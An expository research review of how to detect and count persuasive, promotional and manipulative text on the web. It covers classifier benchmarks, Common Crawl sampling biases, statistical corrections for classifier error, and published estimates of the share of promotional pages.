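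The subtler texts used the word "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. A sentence such as "This ruinous bridge will bankrupt our town" might become "Some residents might ask whether the town can afford the bridge", which could turn readers against the bridge just as well. The rewriting may also have removed some of the persuasion, in which case "no" would sometimes be a reasonable answer. When pairs of annotators checked 400 of the generated English texts, nearly 98 percent met the criteria for persuasion. However, that figure combines all four methods, and a text qualified if it contained any one of six broad strategies.

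Classifiers with similar F1 scores can also make different mixes of errors, which matters a lot for counting. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.897 on the freely written news texts from three of the four models, most likely because it caught all 500 persuasive passages and wrongly flagged 115 non-persuasive ones. If so, its score of 0.74 on human writing means that it caught about 361 of the 500 persuasive passages, since the non-persuasive passages were the same in every test. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 444 caught and 232 wrongly flagged.

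GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash have almost the same F1, but GPT-4.1 Mini would label 48 percent of the test passages persuasive and Gemini 2.0 Flash would label 68 percent. The true share was 50 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini comes close only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, which they wouldn't do in a crawl where persuasive passages were rare.

On ChangeMyView, both models did little better than guessing. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 489 of the 500 persuasive passages and 477 of the 500 non-persuasive ones, and GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 407 and 399. This may be due more to the labels than to the models. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ChangeMyView data records whether people said their opinion had changed. If the labels in Persuaficial follow that record, the "non-persuasive" passages are mostly arguments that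 were meant to persuade but failed, so a detector of persuasive intent should flag them.

Other researchers have tried to predict whether an argument will persuade. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) used language models to rate ChangeMyView arguments on qualities such as interest and shareability, and a second program to make the prediction from those ratings. This is a reasonable way to study persuasion, but a classifier trained on successful arguments would miss unsuccessful advertisements.

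### Naming the technique

Much of the work on techniques goes back to a 2019 collection of English news articles in which annotators marked 18 persuasion techniques. SemEval used it for a 2020 task on finding and classifying techniques in fragments of news text. For the 2023 task, the organisers extended the list to 23 techniques and used about 1,700 articles in six languages. Later competitions covered memes, parliamentary debates and social media.

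An older approach labels articles by outlet. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes QProp, a dataset of about 51,000 news articles in which every article from certain websites is labelled propaganda. A fairly simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.83 on it. The 23-technique classifier in the browser tool has a macro F1 of 0.24 and a micro F1 of 0.42, averaged over nine languages, three of which were absent from its training data. Choosing among 23 techniques is much harder than deciding whether an article is propaganda. The QProp score may also overstate how well the classifier detects propaganda, if it learned to recognise outlets instead.

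Average scores hide large differences between techniques. As a baseline, Piskorski and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of three to five characters, such as "trai" and "aitor" in "traitor". They gave it fragments that annotators had already marked as persuasive, so it only had to identify the technique in each one. The table shows F1 for some of the techniques, with the number of labelled fragments in brackets.

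| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.60 (363) | 0.68 (461) |
| Repetition | 0.59 (123) | 0.59 (298) |
| Name-calling | 0.56 (343) | 0.37 (90) |
| Deliberate vagueness or confusion | 0.14 (145) | 0.12 (52) |
| Straw man | 0.06 (54) | 0.00 (38) |
| Appeal to values | 0.03 (56) | 0.41 (236) |
| Guilt by association | 0.00 (31) | 0.00 (32) |

Loaded language and name-calling depend largely on particular words, so even a program that looks only at individual words can often detect them. A straw man is much harder to recognise from a fragment alone, because the fragment doesn't show what the opponent said. The number of examples also affects scores, and probably explains much of the difference between the two languages for appeals to values. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in Bulgarian, deliberate vagueness has more examples than repetition and its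 score is about a quarter as high.

The task was harder for the fine-tuned encoders because they classified whole sentences, about half of which contained no technique. Their macro F1 was 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian, which had far fewer training sentences. In Bulgarian, F1 was 0.68 for name-calling, 0.53 for casting doubt on someone and zero for guilt by association. Only two of the Bulgarian test sentences contained guilt by association, so a single correct answer would have raised that score substantially.

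Piskorski and colleagues also prompted five language models to look for the six broad strategies instead of the 25 techniques. When the models had to list every strategy in a sentence, micro F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. When they answered yes or no about one strategy at a time, they did best on attacks on reputation (up to 0.56) and manipulative wording (up to 0.50). No model scored above 0.28 for distraction or 0.27 for calls to act.

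These were small or older models, such as GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and today's strongest models would probably score higher. Their scores would still be limited, because they measure agreement with human labels, and annotators often disagree about techniques. A model can't consistently match labels that a second team of annotators would have assigned differently.

### Comparing two passages

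Comparing passages avoids the question of where persuasion begins. For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, annotators read a text alongside a paraphrase of it. They chose the one with more persuasive language and said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. The researchers converted these answers to scores of 1, 2 or 3, with a minus sign if the annotator preferred the other text. If S(X|X′) is the score of text X against its paraphrase X′, then:

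S(X|X′) = −S(X′|X)

They fine-tuned an encoder to predict the scores and showed it every pair in both orders, so that it would learn to reverse the sign when the texts were swapped. Annotators had to choose which text was more persuasive, so they could not give a score of zero. An average near zero can mean that the texts are about equally persuasive or that the annotators disagreed.

Language models can make such comparisons without training, but the order of the texts affects their answers. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) first asked a model to choose the more persuasive of two messages. The model tended to favour whichever message was in a particular position, so the paper had it score each message separately from 1 to 10 instead. *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024) describes another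 remedy, in which GPT-4 judges each pair under two prompts and the pair counts as a tie if the answers differ.

These scores measure how persuasive the wording seems, which may not match how much it persuades people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, for example, whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Text analysis confirmed that the wording differed as intended. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. More persuasive wording didn't increase this, and people followed the AI somewhat less often with the most persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones.

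Pairwise scores are useful for checking whether a rewrite is more persuasive than the original, but they don't show how common persuasive text is. A researcher could rank a million web pages from least to most persuasive and still not know how many are persuasive, because the ranking has no natural cut-off. People would have to label some pages to find one.

### From political text to ordinary web pages

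Politics dominates the labelled data. The war between Russia and Ukraine is a topic in 44 percent of the documents in the Slavic corpus, and two of the three English sources in Persuaficial are news articles and posts by diplomats and officials. *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) introduced another hand-labelled dataset, for research on political communication. These datasets probably contain few shop pages or recipe blogs for a classifier to learn from. "Time is running out" may be an appeal for action in a parliamentary speech, but on a shop page it may only mean that a sale ends on Friday.

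A classifier's error rate can vary greatly with the source of the text. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini wrongly flagged about 23 percent of the non-persuasive news passages in Persuaficial and about 80 percent of those from ChangeMyView, assuming the labels are correct. Fine-tuned classifiers may be especially vulnerable to a change of source. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) found that BERT, a widely used encoder, did worse than prompted language models on datasets it hadn't trained on. The task was detecting disinformation, but the problem is likely to be similar for persuasion. None of these studies measured error rates on product pages.

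Training data is also scarce for manipulation. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that no existing dataset labelled both rational persuasion and manipulation, and describes a plan to build one. A classifier trained to detect persuasion in general has no examples that would teach it to tell the two apart.

Even on familiar material, classifiers can mistake emotional wording for an intent to persuade. Gong and colleagues' Persuasion Index makes this easy to see, because its rules are public. It rates a text on 15 dimensions, including evidence, politeness, emotion and urgency, mostly by matching words and phrases against lists. Many of the 55 features that make up these dimensions use the same formula, in which *r* is the number of matches per 100 tokens:

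score = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

Two matches per 100 tokens give a score of 0.63, and eight give 0.98. Gong and colleagues present the scores as descriptions of wording, not judgements of whether a claim is true or an argument is good. Using a high score as evidence of strategic intent would require a further assumption. A survivor's account of a flood could score high on emotion without trying to persuade anyone, while a calm but misleading investment page could score low.

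More advanced classifiers also tend to do best on techniques with obvious wording, so they may flag a furious but sincere blog post and miss a polite one that misrepresents an opponent.

Persuasion by omission is even harder to detect. A hotel's website may describe the sea view accurately and leave out the motorway behind the building. A buying guide may compare five vacuum cleaners and omit a cheaper one that pays the publisher no commission. Annotators who mark words can't mark missing information, and a classifier given only the page has no other source to compare it with. Both pages may well be strategic, but a count based on techniques will probably miss many like them.

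The wording of the prompt also changes a language model's results. *PCoT* tested five models on 536 English articles from the 2023 SemEval data. Prompts that only named the six strategies gave an average micro F1 of 0.66. Adding definitions of the strategies and their techniques raised the average to 0.72, while using the same definitions with a separate prompt for each strategy gave 0.69.

Some prompts effectively contain a threshold for classifying text as persuasive. The Persuaficial detection prompt includes an instruction to be very conservative and to answer "No" "when you are not fully sure". This should reduce false alarms but miss more persuasion, and it may partly explain the sharp drop on subtle texts. Modzelewski and colleagues didn't report results without the instruction, so the size of its effect is unknown. Removing it might noticeably increase the share of text classified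 as persuasive in the same crawl.

Long pages are also hard to classify because most of these classifiers work on sentences or short passages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 23 percent of non-persuasive passages, and a page counts as persuasive if any of its passages is flagged. If the errors were independent, 93 percent of ten-passage pages with no persuasion would be counted as persuasive. Errors on the same page are probably related, which would lower that figure, but it could still be well above 23 percent.

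### Classifiers on general web corpora

Searches for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that runs a persuasion-technique classifier over a general web crawl. The closest study is by Idahl and colleagues, who used their propella-1 model to label about three billion documents, most of them web pages from large training corpora. The labels include the five-level commercial bias scale and a category for opinion pieces that aim to persuade, but they don't cover individual persuasion techniques.

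*The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) labels the tone, content and purpose of 95 million chunks of web text. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 84 percent of the chunks and "Informational" to 80 percent. The remaining chunks can't be taken as the persuasive share, because each chunk has about seven tone labels on average and a sales pitch could be labelled both "matter-of-fact" and promotional. The chunks also come from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, so they don't represent web text as a whole. Monson doesn't give a share for persuasive tone.

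Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to studying persuasion techniques on this scale. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours using 3,936 graphics processors. A more serious problem is that there appears to be no large sample of ordinary web pages, including shops, blogs and company sites, that people have labelled for persuasion. Without one, researchers could run a technique classifier over a whole crawl but couldn't tell how many of its labels were wrong.

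## Sampling a crawl and correcting the count

Researchers can estimate how much of a crawl is promotional by labelling a random sample of its pages. If they draw 1,000 pages and 300 are promotional, the share in the whole crawl is probably between 27 and 33 percent. That range accounts only for chance differences between the sample and the crawl. The crawl may also differ from the web, and if a classifier labels the pages, its mistakes can easily move the result by more than three points.

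### Which pages reach the crawl

When Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, asked on Common Crawl's public forum where the crawler gets its addresses, the engineer Sebastian Nagel answered that they come from links on publicly visible pages and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. The crawler can't fetch everything it finds. In a reply to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel described the crawl as a stratified sample, in which each domain (a registered name such as example.com) gets a quota of pages. The quota depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to it. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula for a site *v*:

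H(*v*) = sum of 1 ÷ d(*v*, *u*) over all other sites *u*

Here d(*v*, *u*) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. A site with three others one link away and four others two links away scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. Spammers often build link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to look popular. Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to inflate this way than PageRank, an older measure that gives more weight to links from important sites.

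Common Crawl's ranking of domains seems to reduce the spam in its crawls. Burchell and colleagues had people read samples of cleaned web text in 22 languages, and the readers judged about 10 percent of it unnatural on average. The rate in newer Common Crawl text was roughly half that in older crawls, probably because Common Crawl began ranking domains by harmonic centrality in 2017. A count of search spam in a recent crawl therefore likely understates the amount on the web.

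Well-linked domains also appear repeatedly across crawls. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model each crawl of two to three billion addresses as containing all of a persistent core of domains and part of a changing fringe. If the core made up 10 percent of all domains and a crawl reached 30 percent of the fringe, the core would make up 27 percent of the domains in that crawl.

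Even so, according to Common Crawl, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in the crawl because its crawler avoids overloading servers and respects robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what crawlers should leave alone. Some publishers use that file to keep the crawler out altogether. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Common Crawl also misses anything behind a login or inside an app, including much of social media.

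Other gaps are less obvious. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, estimates that a single crawl in 2024 did not fetch 58 million known pages that a quality filter would have kept. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages on each host resemble the fetched ones. (A host is a full site name such as blog.example.com, so one domain can have several.) Most of the affected hosts fitted no category, but the rest were mainly news outlets and scholarly repositories. Common Crawl (2026) reports that its crawler revisits pages less and less often if they rarely change. One month's crawl may therefore contain too many shop pages with changing prices and too few old essays.

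These biases push the measured promotional share in different directions. Leaving out spam lowers it, while leaving out journalism and scholarship raises it. Leaving out social media could do either, since it contains both family news and paid endorsements. Nobody can work out the net effect from the crawl alone, so a share measured in Common Crawl is best read as an estimate for that crawl rather than for the whole web.

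### What text extraction removes

Most banner advertisements don't appear in the extracted text, so a news article with car advertisements on both sides is counted only as a news article, even though a reader would see the advertisements.

The software can also remove text that belongs to the page. Burchell and colleagues used Trafilatura, set to leave out comments and tables. Comments may contain sincere argument or spam, and a table of measurements may be most of the content on a product page. The extracted text took up 62 terabytes, about a fifteenth the size of the pages' code.

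Many researchers then drop short pages. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, and 58 percent of the captured pages passed. A shop page with a photograph, a price and two sentences about a lamp would fail. A promotional share measured after this step could be too low, because the filter removes some of the shortest sales pages.

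### Pages, tokens, domains and readers

Short pages make up a smaller share of tokens than of pages. If 30 percent of the pages in a crawl are product pages averaging 300 tokens, and the other pages average 1,000, product pages make up 11.4 percent of the tokens. To supply more than half of the tokens at these lengths, they would have to be more than about 77 percent of the pages.

Text written or edited by AI, by contrast, probably makes up a larger share of tokens than of pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, it appeared on 30 percent of pages with 300 words or more, compared with 15 percent of pages with fewer than 150 words.

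Researchers can also count domains or weight each page by how many people are likely to see it. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank and divided them into six tiers. The table shows each tier's share of domains, of pages with enough text to analyse, and of exposure, averaged over crawls from 2019 to 2026. Exposure is the share of time that a reader who followed links at random would spend on the tier.

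| Tier | Domains | Pages | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% |
| Upper-middle | 0.009% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Middle | 0.09% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Lower-middle | 0.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Bottom | 9% | 28.3% | 15.4% |
| Tail | 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% |

The top tier has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Small businesses usually have websites to attract customers, so the promotional share would probably be higher in a count of domains than in a count weighted by exposure.

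A company that runs a platform can directly measure how often people see each post. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest weights each post in proportion to its views. A crawl contains no record of views, and PageRank is only a rough substitute.

### Pages from the same host

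Pages on one host tend to be alike. Someone who has read five product pages from a furniture shop learns little from a sixth, and the same is true of a sample that takes many pages from each host. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of sampled pages per host and ρ is the correlation between pages on the same host. If ρ is 0, pages on a host are no more alike than pages in general, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, every page on a host gets the same label, so sampling 20 pages from it is no more informative than sampling one. Dividing the number of sampled pages by the design effect gives the number of independent pages that would be equally informative.

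With 20 pages per host and a within-host correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. A sample of 10,000 pages is therefore about as precise as 1,500 independent ones. For a category that makes up 30 percent of pages, the margin of error grows from about 0.9 percentage points to 2.3.

Real hosts may be more uniform than that. Ostendorff scored about three million documents from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers, which rated either a document's quality as training data or how well it matched a topic such as science. Differences between hosts accounted for 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores. If promotional labels had a correlation of 0.5 within hosts, the 10,000 pages would give only as much precision as about 950 independently sampled pages. Ostendorff didn't measure promotion, but shops are probably not much less uniform, since most of their pages are product pages.

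Spreading the sample across more hosts reduces this problem. With two pages per host and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect falls to 1.5, and 10,000 pages give about as much precision as 6,700 independent ones. Researchers can avoid the problem almost entirely by drawing pages at random from the whole crawl.

Visokay and colleagues wanted to compare tiers of domains, and a random draw of pages would have produced few from the most central domains. They therefore took every domain in the top tier and a random selection from the others, then drew pages within each domain and weighted the results to match the crawl. A page with a 1 in 500 chance of selection, for example, counts as 500 pages. Their statistical model leaves out the similarity between pages on the same domain, because including it for 505,974 domains would have taken too much computation. They expect this to have little effect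 on the estimates, but their margins of error may be somewhat too narrow.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

If a classifier labels the sampled pages, the share it flags is not the true share. The flagged pages include the promotional pages that it catches and the other pages that it flags by mistake. With *p* as the true share:

flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

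Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-promotional pages that the classifier correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for *p*, which gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

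If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20 percent of pages as promotional, the corrected share of promotional pages is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 14.3 percent. At that share, 143 of every 1,000 pages are promotional. The classifier catches about 114 of them and wrongly flags about 86 of the other 857, for a total of 200, which matches the 20 percent flagged.

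*AraCrypto-ML* (Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the model marked 23.9 percent as promotional. People labelled a random sample of 1,000 of these posts and considered 141 promotional. The model had marked 126 of those 141 as promotional, along with 106 of the other 859, which gives it a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.88. Correcting for these errors lowers the promotional share to 15.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 12.2 to 17.6.

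Many of the model's false alarms were posts full of hype. One said that Bitcoin could make readers millionaires without effort, but its human label was market commentary because it didn't urge anyone to act. It might well count as promotion under another codebook. The correction adjusts the count to match the human labellers' judgments, whether or not they drew the boundary in the right place. When Bessghaier and colleagues used one annotator's labels as the standard, the promotional share was 13.2 percent, and with the other's it was 16.0 percent. The educational share was either 12.7 or 24.0 percent, depending on the annotator.

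The hand-labelled posts alone were enough to estimate the promotional share. They give 14.1 percent, with a margin of error of about two points, and adding the machine labels didn't make this estimate more precise. Machine labels are more useful when the classifier is accurate, or when researchers want to break down a large corpus by year or topic.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative, prediction-powered inference, which starts from the hand-labelled share and adjusts it:

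estimate = hand-labelled share + λ × (flagged share of all pages − flagged share of hand-labelled pages)

λ controls how much weight the classifier gets, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the cryptocurrency study, the model flagged 23.9 percent of all posts but only 23.2 percent of the hand-labelled ones, so the hand-labelled sample probably contained slightly too few promotional posts. Setting λ to 1 raises the estimate from 14.1 to 14.8 percent.

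Neither method can make up for a classifier that hardly distinguishes between the categories. The same paper warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. That figure is about 0.016 for GPT-4.1 Mini on the ChangeMyView posts, where the model did little better than guessing. Because the correction divides by this figure, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of more than 60 points in the result.

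### When the category is rare

A small error in estimating specificity can ruin the count of a rare category, though it hardly matters for a common one. Suppose a classifier for manipulative pages has a sensitivity of 0.60 and flags 1.5 percent of a crawl. If its specificity is 0.99, the corrected share is 0.005 ÷ 0.59, or 0.85 percent. If its specificity is 0.985, the corrected share is zero, because false alarms alone would account for the full 1.5 percent.

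With a specificity of 0.98, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. The category may still be present when the result is set to zero, but the classifier can't separate it from its own false alarms.

Distinguishing a specificity of 0.99 from one of 0.985 takes a lot of labelling. That paper measured specificity on 94 pairs of comments that people had judged not to be similar, and the model got three wrong. That gives a specificity of 0.968, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.91 to 0.99. Estimating a specificity near 0.99 to within a quarter of a percentage point would take roughly 6,000 pages that people had labelled as not manipulative.

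In an example from Dobi and colleagues, one post in a thousand breaks a rule and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, so about half of the flagged posts are false alarms. Missed cases distort the count less, since missing 10 percent of violations lowers it by only 10 percent. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

Researchers can also label more pages from the parts of a crawl where cases are likely. Suppose 1 percent of pages are manipulative, and a rough classifier picks out a tenth of the crawl that contains 80 percent of them. A random sample of 1,000 pages would include about 10 manipulative ones. If annotators instead label 500 pages from the suspicious tenth and 500 from the rest, they would find about 40 in the first group and one in the second. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the crawl gives 0.1 × 8 percent + 0.9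 × 0.2 percent, or about 1 percent. Pinterest's system samples posts in a similar way, using risk scores to choose which posts to label but not to decide their labels.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studies the roughly one in a thousand police crash reports that document a pregnancy. It applies the correction only to reports selected by an initial search, 78 percent of which were true cases. This keeps the calculation stable, but the corrected count leaves out cases the search missed unless someone also checks a sample of the remaining reports.

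### Error rates from another corpus

A correction is only as accurate as the error rates that go into it, and rates taken from a published benchmark can be wrong for web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, to flag 1 percent of the human-written text in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, almost none of which can contain AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. It flagged 4.5 percent of pages in English only and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language.

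On another benchmark, the detector had a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.72. Correcting the count with those figures would wrongly put AI text at 39 percent of bilingual pages from a period when there was practically none. The false positives were concentrated on certain domains, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates rather than to the writing.

Error rates change between corpora partly because the mix of ordinary pages changes. Imagine a classifier for promotional text that wrongly flags 5 percent of encyclopedia articles and 40 percent of hobby blogs. If blogs make up 10 percent of a corpus's non-promotional pages and encyclopedia articles make up the rest, the classifier's specificity is about 0.92. If blogs make up 40 percent, it falls to 0.81. Performance also varies by language. The register classifier that Burchell and colleagues used had an average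 F1 of 77 percent in the five languages on which its developers had trained it and 66 percent in eleven others.

Hand-labelling a small sample from the crawl itself largely solves this problem. Researchers draw perhaps 1,000 pages by the same method as the main sample, and annotators label them without seeing the classifier's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on this crawl, including its blogs and bilingual pages. Dobi and colleagues recommend drawing the validation sample the same way as the main one because examples chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates.

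The sample still needs enough pages from every group that researchers want to compare. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, found that 48 labelled examples per group were too few for a precise corrected figure. A team comparing promotion in English and German pages would need enough labelled pages in each language, because using one error rate to correct both could create a false difference between them or hide a real one.

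### A model from research on AI-written pages

The best example of a repeatable count of web text is Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), though it tracks signs of AI authorship in Common Crawl rather than persuasion, promotion or manipulation. Pew drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. It ran the text of all 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, which scores each text from 0 to 1, and counted pages that scored at least 0.2.

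OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the earliest crawls show how often the detector flags human writing. It flagged 1.09 percent of .com pages in the first half of 2021, and the figure stayed near 1 percent until the end of 2022. The figure then rose in every half-year, reaching 9.35 percent in the first half of 2026. If the detector had only been reacting to ordinary web prose, it should have flagged about the same share of pages in 2021 and 2026.

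Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from Open Pangram's developer. The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of pages, with a kappa of 0.61. The commercial detector flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that most of Open Pangram's flags on such pages were false alarms. The agreement is weaker evidence that the detectors find all the AI text, because two products from one company may miss the same pages. Visokay and colleagues found that the misses of Open Pangram and a later version of the commercial detector overlapped heavily.

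Pew didn't correct its shares for the detector's mistakes. In July 2026, 10 percent of its English pages showed signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 percent for English-only pages a month later. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Correcting for false alarms would lower Pew's figure and widen the gap. If 33 percent of Pew's English pages were AI-written, its version of the detector would have to have missed more than 70 percent of them.

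That is possible because the teams set the detector differently. Pew's cut-off wrongly flagged about 1 percent of early pages, compared with 4.5 percent in the other study, and a stricter cut-off generally misses more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also analysed only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, while Pew used files that contain all of a page's text, including menus. If 58 percent of English pages met the length requirement and none of the others contained AI text, the 33 percent figure would fall to about 19 percent of all English pages. Both studies show a steep rise since 2022, but the level depends heavily on the cut-off and the selection of pages, which a headline figure doesn't show.

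Researchers could copy most of Pew's design to track promotional text, including the random draw of pages and the use of one classifier for every crawl. They couldn't copy the check on false alarms, because Common Crawl has no pages from before advertising existed, when every promotional label would have to be a mistake. People would have to read and label enough pages to measure the false alarms directly.

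## How much of the web is promotion or open persuasion

Promotional pages make up about a fifth of the tokens in the best-documented count of English web text. In several other European languages, about a third of web pages present information to sell or persuade. A broader English count, which includes opinion writing, ranges from 16 to 40 percent of pages. All these figures come from automatic classifiers, and none of the teams corrected them against a hand-labelled sample of the same corpus.

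### Pages that sell or promote

The token count comes from WebOrganizer. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.64 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl. They removed noisy pages with a standard set of rules and dropped duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens, 12 percent of the original. A small classifier then assigned each remaining page to one of 24 formats.

Product Page was the second-largest format, with 11.5 percent of the tokens, after Personal Blog at 22.9 percent. News (Org.), which covers press releases and organisations' blogs, made up 3.4 percent, Spam / Ads 2.2 percent and About (Org.) 1.7 percent. Together with Product Page, these three made up 18.8 percent.

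That total includes some text that doesn't promote anything, such as a ministry's notice about flood warnings or a broken page. It also leaves out the affiliate marketing in listicles (3.1 percent) and user reviews (1.9 percent). Adding both categories would raise the total to 23.8 percent, but it would also count a lot of sincere advice as promotion, such as a camper's warning that a tent leaks. Content Listing (7.9 percent) is even harder to divide because it mixes product catalogues with site maps and search results.

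The other large English count comes from Burchell and colleagues, who labelled documents in HPLT v2 by register. HPLT v2 is a multilingual corpus that a European research project built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Of the English documents, 10.8 percent were labelled only as Informational Persuasion, a register that includes sales pages and editorials. Another 23.6 percent had more than one register, and some of those are promotional too.

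The shares are much higher in some other languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of the corpus, in which Informational Persuasion accounts for 37 percent of Czech documents, 36 percent of Polish and Slovak ones, 33 percent of Danish, 32 percent of French and Dutch, and 31 percent of German. In all seven, it is more common than Narrative, the register that contains news and many blogs. The paper singles out one subregister, Description with Intent to Sell, as common in the larger European languages.

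Idahl and colleagues also found large differences between languages when they used propella-1 to rate commercial bias. They compared German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish documents from FineWeb-2, a multilingual training corpus whose developers used the same crawl and processing steps for every language. Commercial bias and information density varied more across the six languages than the other properties did, while educational value was fairly uniform. They think the differences probably reflect what people publish in each language rather than the processing.

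### Pages with more than one purpose

A travel agency's guide to Lisbon may describe the city accurately for a thousand words and then offer a weekend package. WebOrganizer's classifier assigns such a page only one format. The HPLT classifier can assign it two registers, which is more realistic but makes the total amount of promotion harder to calculate.

Whether a page counts as mixed depends on the confidence threshold, which was 0.4 for the English count. If the Lisbon guide scored 0.55 for Informational Description and 0.45 for Informational Persuasion, it would get both labels and count as mixed. With a threshold of 0.5, it would count only as description. Burchell and colleagues published the scores along with the labels, so other researchers can choose a different threshold.

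The published shares don't show which registers the mixed pages combine, but they do set limits on the total. Informational Persuasion and Opinion are the two registers with the most openly persuasive text. Alone, they cover 10.8 and 5.4 percent of documents:

lowest possible share = 10.8 + 5.4 = 16.2 percent

highest possible share = 10.8 + 5.4 + 23.6 = 39.8 percent

The lower figure is right if no mixed page belongs to either register, and the higher one if every mixed page belongs to at least one. For Informational Persuasion alone, the same calculation gives a range of 10.8 to 34.4 percent.

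The true share is unlikely to be at either the lower or the upper limit. A rough middle estimate comes from assuming that each mixed page has two independent registers, each as likely to be persuasive as the register of an unmixed page. Informational Persuasion and Opinion make up 22 percent of single-register pages, so about 39 percent of mixed pages would include at least one of them. This adds 9 points to the lower limit, for a total of about 25 percent. The true figure could well be higher, because shop and hotel pages often combine description with selling.

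These limits account only for the uncertainty about mixed pages. They assume that every label is correct and exclude the 2.5 percent of documents that got no label. They also count all Opinion text as persuasive, although that register includes product reviews and personal advice. The narrower range for Informational Persuasion is more suitable for measuring promotion alone, but even that includes some political editorials.

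WebOrganizer gives a single figure instead of a range, but its pages are no less mixed. The large language model that supplied its training labels had low confidence about the format of 21 percent of pages, close to the 23.6 percent of HPLT documents with several registers. The two percentages measure different things, since a model can have low confidence for other reasons, such as missing text. Still, both suggest that a fifth to a quarter of web pages don't fit neatly into one category.

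### How far to trust the labels

Early studies of web registers started from a list of text types that researchers presumed were typical of the web, according to *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can't use such a list to estimate what share of the whole web each type makes up, because it leaves out whatever they didn't think of. In 2015, Jesse Egbert, Douglas Biber and Mark Davies addressed this with the hand-labelled CORE corpus, which *Beyond the English Web* (2021) describes as the first dataset to cover the full range of registers on the open, searchable English web.

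CORE is the nearest thing to a human baseline for the HPLT figures, and its annotators often disagreed about a text's main register. *Beyond the English Web* notes that some documents don't clearly fit a single register, or any at all. Some pages in HPLT v2 therefore have several labels or none partly because the text itself is hard to classify, not just because the classifier made errors.

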